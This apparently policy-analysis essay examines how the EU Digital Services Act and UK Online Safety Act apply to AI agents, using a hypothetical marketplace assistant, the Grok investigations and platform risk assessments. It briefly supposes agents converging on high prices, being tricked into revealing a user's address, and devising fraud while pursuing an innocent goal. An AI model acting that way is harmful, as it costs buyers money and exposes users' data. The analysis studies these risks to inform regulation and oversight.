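Suppose thousands of sellers' agents settle on the same high price for second-hand bicycles. Buyers pay more, which is a consumer-protection concern, and Recital 81 mentions the misuse of a service for "hampering competition". "Misuse" suggests intent, but here each seller asked their agent only for a good price.

If the agents are all copies of the marketplace's own assistant, the high prices stem from the functioning of its service, and it can change how the assistant sets them. If the agents come from fifty companies, the marketplace still has to consider the high prices as a risk from the use of its service. It can see the prices but can't see the agents' instructions or tell why they reached the same figure.

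Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, the EU's newer law on AI systems and models. The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Under the DSA, systemic risk depends on how many people use a service and what harms it may cause, so a simple system that reaches millions of people can create a systemic risk.

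The difference matters for agents because a shopping agent doesn't need one of the world's most advanced models to lose people's money. The AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to the most advanced models, and a risk that ordinary models also pose may not qualify. Hacker and colleagues give discrimination at scale as an example of a serious risk that the definition may miss for this reason.

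They also warn that systemic failures can arise when AI agents interact. They compare this to finance, where researchers have long studied how one bank's failure spreads to others, a danger that examining each bank separately would miss. They propose judging AI risks by how much damage they do, whether the harm is collective, whether it can be reversed, and how complex the connections are. The bicycle prices would score highly on connections and collective harm, although buyers could recover their money if someone discovered the problem.

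The DSA names a wider range of harms than the AI Act, but this advantage is smaller for harms from interacting agents because each provider assesses only its own service. Jóźwiak reports that it is unclear whether a provider must also assess risks across platforms, and that the companies did not do so in their first reports. Under Recital 88, providers should cooperate when they share a risk, and Article 45 allows the Commission to invite other companies to help write a code of conduct. These codes are voluntary, so the makers of fifty small shopping agents could decline the invitation.

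The scope of the DSA's risk groups also affects what must be assessed separately under the AI Act. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, explains that when a designated service contains an AI model, meeting the DSA's risk duties normally counts as meeting the AI Act's too, except for risks the DSA doesn't cover. A company that excludes break-ins from its DSA assessment therefore can't rely on that assessment to satisfy the AI Act's duties on break-ins.

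### The duty to assess before launch

The pre-launch duty matters because an annual assessment could come too late for an agent that starts making payments the day after the last report. The duty applies to new "functionalities" that are likely to have "a critical impact on the risks identified" under Article 34.

The European Commission's investigation of Grok on X concerns how this duty applies to an AI feature. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. It is also examining whether X made a separate risk assessment before deploying those functions and sent it to the Commission.

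Users had asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. PPC Land points out that opening a case does not prejudge its result.

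The case is still undecided, but it already shows that it can be hard to tell which launch triggers the duty. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that X had deployed Grok in various ways since 2024, including to generate text and images and to add context to posts. If Grok as a whole is the "functionality", X had to assess it before its first launch. If each major new ability counts separately, X also had to assess image editing before offering it. The second reading fits the text better, because Article 34 refers to functionalities within a service and the Commission refers to "Grok's functionalities" in the plural.

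Agents tend to develop in similar stages. The marketplace's assistant might first write listings, then post them, and a few months later accept payments. On the second reading, the marketplace would need a new assessment when the assistant gains the power to spend money, even though the product keeps its name. It is less clear whether the marketplace would need one if the provider replaces only the underlying model, because the interface stays the same but the new model may attempt tasks that the old one never tried.

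Read literally, the words "risks identified" cover only risks that the provider has already found. A company that never considered agents could therefore say that its new agent has no impact on any identified risk, which would reward it for a poor assessment. The Commission's announcement avoids this problem by referring to a critical impact on "X's risk profile", which is broad enough to include new risks. This matters for X because Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports had assessed Grok.

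A decision against X would help to settle when platforms must assess AI features, but it would do less to settle which harms those assessments must cover. Grok's images are content, and child sexual abuse material is illegal everywhere in the EU. The decision would leave open whether a lawful transaction, such as a bad purchase made by an AI assistant, can be a systemic risk.

### Which safeguards work on actions?

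Article 35 requires providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, and lists eleven kinds of measure as examples. Several mainly concern content, such as faster removal of illegal posts and labels on realistic AI-generated images. These would help with a false review, but not with a mistaken payment or a leaked address.

Other measures listed in Article 35 would work for an agent's actions. They include changing a service's "design, features or functioning", testing its algorithms and supervising its activities more closely, though the article doesn't mention confirmation steps or spending limits by name.

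| Safeguard | Basis in Article 35(1) | Effect in Anna's sale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | Design and features | Anna sees the 40-euro offer before the assistant accepts it | People may click "yes" without reading |
| Price or spending limit | Design and features | The assistant can't sell for less than Anna's minimum | It does nothing about a leaked address |
| Restricted permissions | Design and features | The assistant can post listings but can't delete them or sign in to other sites | The assistant can do fewer useful tasks |
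| Tests with simulated buyers | Testing of algorithmic systems | The provider learns that a persuasive stranger can obtain the address | Real buyers may try something new |
| Activity logs and alerts | Supervision of activities | Staff notice double charges and refund the buyers | The first buyers have already paid twice |

The Commission has already suggested some measures of this kind. In the TikTok case it suggested changing the app's design, and in the Meta case it proposed checking who is behind advertisements and sharing warnings about suspected scams with banks. Similar cooperation with banks could help when an agent makes payments, since a bank may notice a strange series of purchases even if each purchase looks normal to the shop.

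A marketplace has fewer options when the agent belongs to another company. It can't add a confirmation step to that agent, but it can ask Anna to confirm large sales on its own site, limit how quickly an account sends messages, or delay deleting listings so she has time to object.

Providers must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, and they should avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of their service (Recital 86). If Anna had to approve every search and draft, the assistant would save her little time. The marketplace could instead ask for her approval only when the assistant is about to spend money, give out personal data or do something she can't undo.

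## Have the published EU risk assessments dealt with agents?

The EU's official overview of platforms' risk assessments contains one sentence about AI agents. The overview comes from the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators that must report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. Its second report, dated 1 July 2026, draws on the assessments and audits of 25 designated services, including Google Search, Bing, Amazon, Facebook, Instagram and X (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). The companies sent these documents to regulators between 17 February 2025 and 16 February 2026, before the Commission designated ChatGPT.

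### One sentence about agents

The sentence appears in a list of factors that can make risks to children worse. In it, the Board reports that some civil society groups worry about "AI tools, including agents and chatbots" inside large platforms. They are concerned about child sexual abuse material, misinformation, cyberbullying and grooming, all harms from content or from contact between people. The report never describes an agent paying for something, deleting files or signing in to another company's system.

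The word "agentic" also appears once, in the annex, where the Board lists a December 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics called *Prompt, Upload, Repeat: Agentic AI Accounts Flood TikTok*. The Board doesn't discuss agentic accounts in the main text. The closest passage is about accounts that post sexualised images of minors and often show "coordinated or automated patterns of behaviour".

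Chatbots come up more often, usually because of the text they produce. The Board quotes Democracy Reporting International, an elections group, which found that several chatbots gave wrong or invented information about candidates and voting rules when asked basic questions. One chatbot is a safeguard that offers support to people who search pornographic sites for child abuse material. Generative AI appears throughout the Board's second report, nearly always as a tool for making harmful content.

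Some of the risks in the report still resemble the five kinds of agent harm:

| Agent harm | Closest risk in the Board's second report | Cause the Board gives |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Realistic fake reviews in large numbers | Malicious actors using generative AI |
| Transaction | Subscription traps and compulsive shopping | Scammers, and designs that encourage repeated buying |
| Intrusion | Stalking through surveillance apps | Abusive partners |
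| Disclosure | Accidental release of private or location data | None |
| Coordination | Botnets and fake accounts that try to influence elections | People running the campaigns |

Only the disclosure risk, as worded, could cover an agent's mistake. For example, the marketplace's assistant could accidentally release private data by sending Anna's address to the wrong person. The other rows describe people who intend harm or designs that tempt users to act, and none covers someone losing money because software bought the wrong thing.

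The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025. Its key findings included some on generative AI, mental health and the protection of minors, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

### What the companies have assessed

The Board quotes from the 2025 assessments of designated services run by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and X, all of which also offer AI assistants. The Google passage includes the risk that generative AI could help offenders groom or blackmail children. The Bing passage is about discrimination, and the Amazon passage is about brokers who pay for fake reviews. Meta describes offenders who return to Facebook through new accounts, and mentions "nudification" tools as a trend that may affect Instagram. X lists anonymous profiles and direct messages among the features that can increase hate speech.

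None of these passages concerns an assistant that acts for a user. But the Board chose them as illustrations, so they reflect the risks the regulators considered worth quoting, and the full assessments may still discuss agents.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that companies now consider generative AI across all the harms they assess, whereas in 2025 most rated AI as an emerging threat. Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress reported that generative AI had made fake reviews harder to tell from real ones. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically.

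Google's additions come closest to dealing with agents because they concern what happens between a user and an AI system when nothing is posted publicly, though they are still about conversation. The AliExpress and TikTok examples are about content that people make with AI and then upload.

Some companies had not yet published their 2026 documents when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library of the reports, which should make it easier to look for mentions of agents across companies. The library matches exact words, though, so a search for "agent" will miss a company that calls its product a "shopping assistant".

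A company that leaves its agent out of the assessment may be breaking the law. The Commission's decision against Temu was the first to find a company in breach of the DSA's risk-assessment rules, according to the European Board for Digital Services. That decision concerned illegal products, which are a well-known risk for a marketplace. A company could argue more plausibly that it had not foreseen an agent's mistakes, but that argument will weaken as agent incidents become better known.

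### From launch to publication

A provider writes its own risk assessment and sends it to the Commission and to the national regulator where it has its EU base. An independent auditor then checks whether the provider has met its DSA obligations, and the provider has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations in an audit implementation report. DSA Article 42(4) requires the provider to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit report.

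Because this deadline depends on the audit, the public may wait more than a year for an assessment. The first assessments date from 2023, but companies only began publishing them in late November 2024 (Albert, 2024, *DSA risk assessment reports*). Some companies now publish sooner. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) has the date 28 August 2025 in its file name and came out that December. Google says it published the report voluntarily and earlier than the law requires.

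Suppose the marketplace follows Google's timetable and its assistant starts making payments on 1 September 2025, just after the annual assessment. The next assessment is due in August 2026, and the public can read it in December, 15 months after the launch. If the Board keeps to its current schedule, it will not cover that assessment until its third overview report, in mid-2027.

A provider must assess critical new features before launch and send the assessment to the Commission and the national regulator, but it can wait to publish the assessment with the rest of that year's documents. The Commission may therefore already have unpublished assessments of agents.

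Published versions can also have gaps. In September 2024, a complainant who had asked the Commission for a large social media company's 2023 risk assessment went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* identifies the platform as X and reports that the Ombudsman wanted the widest possible access, including to parts that X had censored. The Commission did not follow the Ombudsman's recommendations, and the Ombudsman closed the case in May 2026 with a finding of maladministration. Platforms would have an obvious reason to redact details of an agent's safeguards, since a description of how an assistant detects fraud could help people evade it.

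The audits are unlikely to fill these gaps. Whether a search engine passed or failed doesn't show whether the auditor looked at its assistant. Google (2025) calculates that it complied with 94% of the obligations in its latest audit, yet each of its services received a negative overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG compared the 2024/2025 audits and found the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, such as complaint handling.

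Auditors can challenge a company's reasoning, however. Pornhub argued in its 2026 assessment that site-wide age verification would push people towards less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor could also reject a company's claim that its agent posed no systemic risk, though only after the agent had been in use for some time.

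### Missing numbers and outside culprits

The most detailed critique of the Board's first report comes from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, argues that the Board mostly summarised what companies and civil society groups had already published. Readers could not trace many of the report's claims to a source, and the Board listed safeguards without judging whether they worked.

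Both complaints apply to the second report's treatment of agents. The Board attributes its one sentence about them to "some CSOs" (civil society organisations). The report's annex names 33 organisations and other experts that sent in evidence, so a reader can't tell who raised the concern or what they had seen. The Board again declines to call any safeguard a "best" or even "good" practice, explaining that the DSA is still at an early stage. A company designing a confirmation step for payments will therefore find no official view on whether such steps work.

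The companies' risk scores are also hard to compare. Watolla found that in the 2024 assessments Snapchat rated the severity of risks on three levels, Pinterest on four and Meta on five, while Google used no scale. Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before safeguards and tier 2 after them, without giving separate scores for probability and severity. Scores like these would be of little use for judging an agent's risks, because tier 2 could mean that the agent often makes small mistakes or that it very rarely empties someone's bank account.

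The Board wrote that its first report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", meaning risks that had already caused harm. One of Watolla's objections rests on misreading this to mean that the report covered only such risks. The Board repeats the statement in its second report, which describes possible harms and leaves out incidents. Leaving them out is a separate problem for agents, because incidents are some of the best evidence of what agents do wrong.

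The Board also reports that some civil society groups have called on companies to publish metrics such as the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a feature and compares the outcomes. The civil society groups were discussing recommender systems and interface design, but the method would suit agents even better. The marketplace could give half its sellers an assistant that asks before accepting an offer and the other half an assistant that accepts without asking, then publish how many sales each group tried to cancel. That would show whether the confirmation step protects people like Anna. Companies could also publish how often users reverse their agent's actions and how often testers trick the agent into revealing an address.

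The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a US research institute that works on technology policy and design, has focused on what the assessments leave out about design. The Board's annex lists two February 2026 articles in which KGI's Chapman and Steinberg compare EU assessments with evidence from US litigation, including *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don't*. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, whereas a company chooses what to put in its assessment. The same difference would matter for agents, because much of the evidence about what an agent does unsupervised is in the company's own tests and logs.

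A related criticism is that companies blame outsiders. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe reviewed the assessments published in November 2025 and found that platforms largely ignored risks from their own structure and presented threats to elections and public debate as the work of external actors. Watolla found the same attitude in X's 2024 assessment, where the company emphasised "bad actors" who misuse the service. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI features make sexualised fake images cheaper to produce, but according to Scott and Jahangir it treats these images mostly as something people make elsewhere.

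This habit of looking for causes outside the company would do more damage in an assessment of agents than in one of posts. Users write most of the posts on a platform, so the habit is at least partly justified there. But when a company's own assistant sells a bicycle for a tenth of its value, there may be no bad actor involved.

Some companies do examine their own products, though. Zalando's 2025 assessment considers whether its interface could seem addictive or manipulative, and Shein's covers design features that lead people to spend compulsively. A marketplace that can assess these risks can also assess the risk that an AI assistant will spend too much on a user's behalf.

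### Could researchers see what agents do?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from designated services. Article 40(12) lets them access data that is already public on the service. Article 40(4) also lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The Board's second report mentions research based on this access only as something that should improve future editions.

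Public data is most useful for studying harms from published content. If agents post fake reviews from thousands of accounts, researchers can collect the reviews and look for patterns. A mistaken purchase, a leaked address or a guessed password leaves nothing on a public page, so researchers need internal data to study most of what agents do.

A company that runs its own agent probably has that data. The marketplace's logs could show what Anna asked for, which steps the assistant took, whether it asked her first and whether she later complained. With enough records, researchers could estimate how often the assistant misprices goods. They would have to protect the personal data in the logs and show that mispriced sales are relevant to a systemic risk, which companies may dispute. The marketplace could also ask the regulator to change the researchers' data request if sharing the data would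 expose trade secrets or weaken security.

Researchers can learn less from the marketplace's logs when Anna uses another company's agent, because that company holds her instructions and the agent's intermediate steps. The company has no duty to share them under Article 40 unless the agent belongs to a designated service. Researchers could see that the bicycle sold for 40 euros, but not whether Anna or her agent had accepted the price.

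ChatGPT could become an important exception, but its first assessment as a very large online search engine was not yet due in early December 2026. Article 40 covers only systemic risks from the designated service, so whether researchers can get data on what ChatGPT's agent buys, sends or deletes will depend on the scope of the designation, which is unsettled.

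## When is an AI agent part of a service the UK's Online Safety Act covers?

The basic duties in the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* apply to a service even if no regulator has designated it. If a service fits one of the Act's definitions and has links with the UK, its provider must assess the risks. A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, if it targets the UK market, or if people in the UK can use it and its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The company behind an AI agent therefore has to work out for itself whether the definitions apply.

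### Three routes into the Act

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot that is, or is part of, a user-to-user service, a search service, or a service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio.

Under section 3, a service is user-to-user if one user's content may reach another user of the same service. A function that allows such sharing is enough, even if nobody has used it and however small a part of the service it is. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) applies this test to services where several people can talk to a chatbot in a group, where users can share a chatbot's output with one another, or where users can build their own chatbots and offer them to others. ChatGPT's public collection of custom GPTs seems to fit the last of these descriptions.

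Many agents fall outside the definition of a user-to-user service because of the words "of the service". When Anna's standalone assistant messages a buyer on the marketplace, the buyer is a user of the marketplace but not of the assistant, so the message doesn't make the assistant a user-to-user service. The marketplace is one because its members see one another's listings and messages.

The search route is wider, and it also covers more than its EU counterpart. An agent that compares bicycle prices at just two shops could be a search service in the UK, though it would fall far short of the EU definition. According to Ofcom's letter, a standalone AI tool is a search service if it provides "live" internet results. The letter's example is a tool that answers a health question from advice websites and patient forums.

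A service that the Act covers only because it can generate pornographic images has much lighter duties. It must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from those images, but Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that its duties essentially end there. The provider of an agent covered only in this way wouldn't have to assess the risk of illegal content.

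Ofcom also said in its 2025 statement that chatbots fall outside the Act if they let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search multiple websites or databases when they respond, and cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot that fails any of these conditions is regulated.

### Why web search matters more than the power to act

None of these conditions depends on what the software can do in the outside world. Suppose Anna can choose between two agents. One searches the web for the going price of second-hand bicycles and then posts her listing. The other posts the listing, answers her email and tidies her files, using only the accounts she has connected to it. The Act probably covers the first agent as a search service but may not cover the second, even though the second could do more damage.

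The Act would probably also apply to the second agent if its provider added web search, even though web search doesn't make an agent more likely to delete the wrong file. Coverage through search depends on an ability that, as the DRCF notes, agents share with ordinary assistants, rather than on the ability that distinguishes agents from them.

The second agent might still count as a search service. To answer a question about Anna's week, it may search her inbox, her calendar and her stored files, which are arguably three databases. Ofcom's letter and its 2025 statement don't discuss searches of a user's own accounts. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* suggests that the definition is mainly meant to separate general search services from the search box inside a single website, which doesn't settle whether this agent is covered. Read literally, the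 definition could cover a lot of office software, so Ofcom has a practical reason to prefer a narrower reading.

It can also be unclear who provides the search when an agent sends queries to another company's search engine and reads the results. Taylor Wessing asks whether the agent's provider has enough control to be a search provider, or is just a user of the other company's engine. If it is just a user, its agent could search the web without the provider owing any search duties.

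The Act does not regulate everything that a covered agent produces. In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that the duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally outside these duties, even if the chatbot searches the web for other requests.

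Section 57 defines search results as content "presented to a user" in response to "a search request made by the user". Rei-Anderson doubts that this includes searches a chatbot runs for the user. The doubt seems overstated for an ordinary chatbot, because the Act defines search as "search by any means" and a person who asks for today's news is plainly requesting a search.

The point is stronger for agents. Anna asked the agent to sell her bicycle. She never asked it to search, and it decided by itself to look up prices. If it reads fifty listings and shows her none, it has presented nothing to her.

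Section 57 also limits which of the pages an agent visits are covered by the search duties. The duties cover a page that a user reaches by clicking on a search result, but not content from "subsequent interactions" with another company's service. An agent often goes further than that first page. If it opens a shop's website from the results, moves on to a seller's profile and then goes through the checkout, only the first of these pages would be search content.

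### Two versions of Grok

Grok has an account on X and is also available as a standalone service from its maker, xAI. After reports that people were using the Grok account to create and share sexualised images of real people, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop people creating intimate images with the account, but Ofcom kept the investigation open.

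X is a user-to-user service, so its provider must assess and reduce the risk of illegal images spreading there. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) initially covered X's duties on illegal content and on children, including whether it had carried out suitable risk assessments.

In its February statement, however, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI, but only over the age checks required of services that publish pornography. It could examine the safeguards against illegal content only on X, even though someone could ask both versions of Grok for the same illegal picture.

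This wasn't a finding that the standalone service was safe, or that the Act could never apply to the images it makes. Ofcom's statement says that such images are in scope if users can share them with other users of the chatbot, so adding a sharing button could bring them into scope even if the model and the images stayed the same.

When Ofcom last updated its page on the X case, on 14 October 2026, it was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision. It had narrowed the investigation to illegal content. Ofcom had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not completed an age check could still reach pornography behind X's age gates. After X fixed the problem, Ofcom stopped pursuing the children's duties for the time being, without deciding whether X had broken them. It planned to publish another update before the end of the year.

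A decision against X would show what Ofcom expects from a platform that builds in an AI system, but it would do little to clarify how the Act applies to a standalone agent. Ofcom set the standalone service aside because of the Act's definitions, which a ruling on X's conduct can't change.

### When a bot counts as a user

An agent outside the Act can still act on a site that the Act covers. Under section 55(4)(a), a user's content includes anything they generate, upload or share through "software or an automated tool applied by the user". Under section 55(4)(b), a bot is a user of a service if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and the service's provider does not control it, directly or through someone else.

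If Anna's agent posts a listing under her account, the listing counts as her content because she applied the tool. Taylor Wessing notes that the user only has to apply the tool, not control it, so a bot hired from another company appears to qualify. This wording suits agents well because Anna may set her agent to work without knowing what it will write.

The rule that treats bots as users matters most when an agent has its own account or nobody can tell who sent it. An agent that reads listings and replies to messages on a marketplace interacts with user-generated content. The marketplace does not control the agent, though the AI company may, so the agent counts as a user of the marketplace.

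In both situations the marketplace has to deal with the agent's posts as it would with a person's. If thousands of agents post fraudulent listings, its risk assessment must cover those listings even though no human typed them. But section 55 places no duties on the agent's provider. The rules determine which content the marketplace must deal with, and they don't make the agent a service that the Act covers.

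A marketplace's own assistant can't be a user, because the marketplace controls it. Taylor Wessing points out that posts from accounts a provider controls are not user-generated content, so the user-to-user duties on illegal content would not apply to them. Most of what the assistant does for Anna would still count as user-generated content, because she applies the tool when she asks it to write her listing. The duties would not cover posts that no user requested, such as an automatic answer to a stranger's public question about the bicycle.

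The same reasoning helps explain the Grok case. Ofcom was concerned that people used the Grok account to create and share images. An image that a user requests and shares can be that user's content, regardless of who controls the bot.

Section 55 excludes emails and text messages from the user-generated content that the Act regulates. If Anna's agent threatens a buyer through the marketplace's message system, the marketplace has to consider that kind of risk, but the user-to-user duties don't apply to the same threat sent by email.

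It is also unclear whether a machine can commit the offence that makes content illegal. Section 59(12) confirms that content from a bot can amount to an offence, but Taylor Wessing notes that it doesn't specify whose intent counts when the offence requires intent. The firm suggests that intent may be easier to infer for a bot that follows fixed rules than for a less predictable AI system. Without the required intent, the site may have no illegal content to act on.

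If bots are users under section 55, then on a site where agents mostly talk to each other, one agent's post that another may read is user-generated content. But the bot rule is part of the definition of user-generated content, and section 3 doesn't repeat it when defining a user-to-user service, so it is unclear whether a message board with no human members would be one. Even if it were, section 9 would require its provider to assess the risk of "individuals who are users" encountering illegal content, and an agent is not an individual. The assessment would have to focus on crimes that the board might help agents commit against people elsewhere.

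### The power to extend the Act

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, gives ministers the power to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The law firm Wiggin says this power is in section 216 of the Online Safety Act. Ministers may use it only for "minimising or mitigating the risk of harms" to people in the UK. The harms must come from illegal AI-generated content or from "the use of AI services for the commission or facilitation of priority offences".

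The power protects individuals, so it would cover a buyer whom an agent defrauds more readily than a company whose server an agent enters. It also requires illegal content or a priority offence, so it would not cover an agent that sells Anna's bicycle for a tenth of its value, as long as the sale is honest.

Within those limits the power is broad. Osborne Clarke explains that an "AI service" is an internet service capable, even in part, of producing AI-generated content. Almost any online agent built on a language model would qualify, because it writes text as it works. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that the proposal allowed ministers to amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, and quotes a critic who objected to using such wide-ranging powers. The objection has some merit because regulations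 get less parliamentary scrutiny than a new Act, although Parliament agreed to the power.

The reference to priority offences is especially useful for applying the Act to agents because it covers what someone does with a service as well as what the service writes. It clearly fits a fraudster who directs an agent to trick people into paying for bicycles that don't exist. It fits less well if the agent devises the fraud itself while following an innocent instruction to earn money, because it is harder to say that anyone used the service to commit a crime.

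### What the government proposed in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation covers image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf", a description that plainly fits AI agents. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

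Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision and are asking only how to close the gap in the Act's coverage. According to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), the proposals concern user-facing generative AI services and leave room for targeted exemptions. The same article lists some code generators among the services the Act does not currently cover, which matters because coding agents can change files and run programs.

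The government has not yet decided which services the new category should cover or what the rules should require, and it asks both questions in its announcement. Agents are part of the proposal but could still be exempted. A broad exemption for tools that only carry out tasks would leave much of the present gap open. An exemption for low-risk tools would be easier to defend, since an agent that fills in expense forms has little opportunity to produce illegal material.

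The proposed duty is also narrower than the list of services suggests. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport describes a duty to assess and reduce the risk that a service "produces illegal content". That wording covers the part of the power on AI-generated content but not the part on using AI services to commit offences.

An agent might help a fraudster by writing false listings, opening accounts and moving the buyers' money. Under the announcement's wording, the agent's provider would have to consider the listings, but perhaps not the accounts or the payments. Reuters lists fraud among the risks the government wants to address, so the final regulations may go further. To cover the whole scheme, they would need to apply to the service's actions as well as its output.

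In February, two months before ministers obtained the power, Rei-Anderson criticised the idea of simply adding chatbots to the Act. The Act is designed to limit the spread of content, and its risk assessments consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content may travel, but a chatbot can harm the one person who reads its reply. Agents fit the Act even less well, because they can cause harm without anyone reading their output, for example by making a wrong payment. A separate category for AI services could avoid part of this problem if the regulations gave it its own duties instead of copying the existing ones.

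Rei-Anderson also warns that the duties could lead providers to monitor private conversations, and that a website offering thousands of AI models for download could hardly assess each one. Agents extend the privacy concern to the inboxes, files and bank accounts they work in. A provider could reduce the need to monitor each user by building limits into the agent, such as refusing to message strangers in bulk.

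### The four forms of deployment in the UK

The table compares the present position with what would probably follow if the regulations match the December 2026 proposals.

| Form of deployment | Under the present Act | After the planned extension |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inside a large search engine or platform | Part of a covered service, though not all of its output is regulated | Its private output would probably be regulated too |
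| Standalone assistant | Covered if it searches several sites or lets users share content | Covered unless an exemption applies |
| Agent that a business builds on a bought model | Usually outside, unless it searches several sites | Probably covered if customers use it directly, subject to exemptions |
| Open-source software on the user's own machine | The program is outside, but the host site is covered | The program is probably still outside, but a remote model might be covered |

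If the marketplace's own assistant helps Anna, the Act already covers the service. Adding an assistant that can post and send messages would very likely be a significant change to the service's design, so the marketplace would have to assess the risks first. The user-to-user duties don't currently cover what the assistant tells Anna in private, because no other user can see it. The extension would make the most difference to these private replies.

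Whether the Act now covers a standalone assistant depends on the product's features. A general assistant with web search is probably a search service already, but the search duties don't cover what it does in Anna's inbox. After the extension, its provider would also have to consider illegal content that the assistant writes there. An assistant that works only inside connected accounts would gain the most new duties, since it may have none now.

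The bicycle shop's agent is usually outside the Act because customers talk only to the agent, and it searches only one database, the shop's own stock. If the agent also checks prices on several other websites, the shop could become the provider of a search service and have to carry out an illegal content risk assessment.

In a similar example, the DRCF says that one retail assistant could raise concerns under data protection, network security, financial, consumer and competition law, and online safety duties, all at once. The shop has other legal duties, but the online safety duties would apply only if its agent met one of the Act's definitions. The DRCF adds that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law, so the shop couldn't avoid its duties by blaming the software.

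After the extension, the shop's agent would probably be an AI service, because it writes to customers over the internet. The word "user-facing" in The News International's account suggests that the rules would apply mainly to the business that offers the agent, not the company that supplies the model. That would put the duty on a small shop that can't retrain the model or inspect how it works, which is a good reason for either an exemption or a matching duty on the supplier. Agents that a company provides only to its own staff may stay outside the rules, because the present Act excludes internal business services that meet certain conditions.

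The laptop version is the hardest to bring under the Act. The Act and the new power apply to internet services, and a program that runs entirely on Anna's computer isn't one. If the program sends its requests to a company's remote model, that company runs an internet service that produces AI-generated content. Whether the company would have to assess what Anna's program does with the answers depends on how the regulations define a user-facing service. Until they define it, the marketplace has the duty to consider what the program posts, and it has to treat the posts as a user's content even though it had no part in building the software.

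## Which agent harms must a UK risk assessment cover?

If fraudsters use a marketplace's built-in assistant to sell bicycles that don't exist, the marketplace should already have assessed that risk under UK law. A standalone assistant that counts only as a search service could help with the same fraud, but its provider would mainly have to consider illegal material in the answers and web pages the assistant shows people.

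### Two illegal-content assessments

Section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the provider of a user-to-user service to assess the risks of both illegal content and priority offences, and to identify the functionalities that increase either risk. Section 10(2)(b) requires the provider to take proportionate measures against the risk of priority offences.

The question about offences applies even if no one reads anything. Suppose a fraudster tells the marketplace's assistant to open twenty seller accounts and move the buyers' money between them. No buyer sees those instructions, but the fraudster is using the service to commit a crime, so the risk belongs in the assessment.

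Section 26, which applies to search services, does not include this question. The provider assesses how likely users are to encounter illegal "search content", which functionalities make this more likely, and how much harm could result. Section 25(1) also limits the duties to the search content and the design, operation and use of the search engine. The Act doesn't say exactly what counts as part of a search engine. But section 226, which identifies who provides one, describes its operations as letting users make search requests and generating responses to them. These operations do not include paying for a bicycle.

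This limit could affect many of the best-known assistants. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) classifies chatbots such as ChatGPT as generative AI search. If such an assistant is only a search service, its provider has to assess the risks from content it finds for people, but not from actions it takes on their behalf.

Even the search part of the assessment is hard to apply to an agent. Search content ends with the first page a user opens from the results. That limit is based on users leaving the search engine to browse by themselves, but someone using an agent may never leave the conversation.

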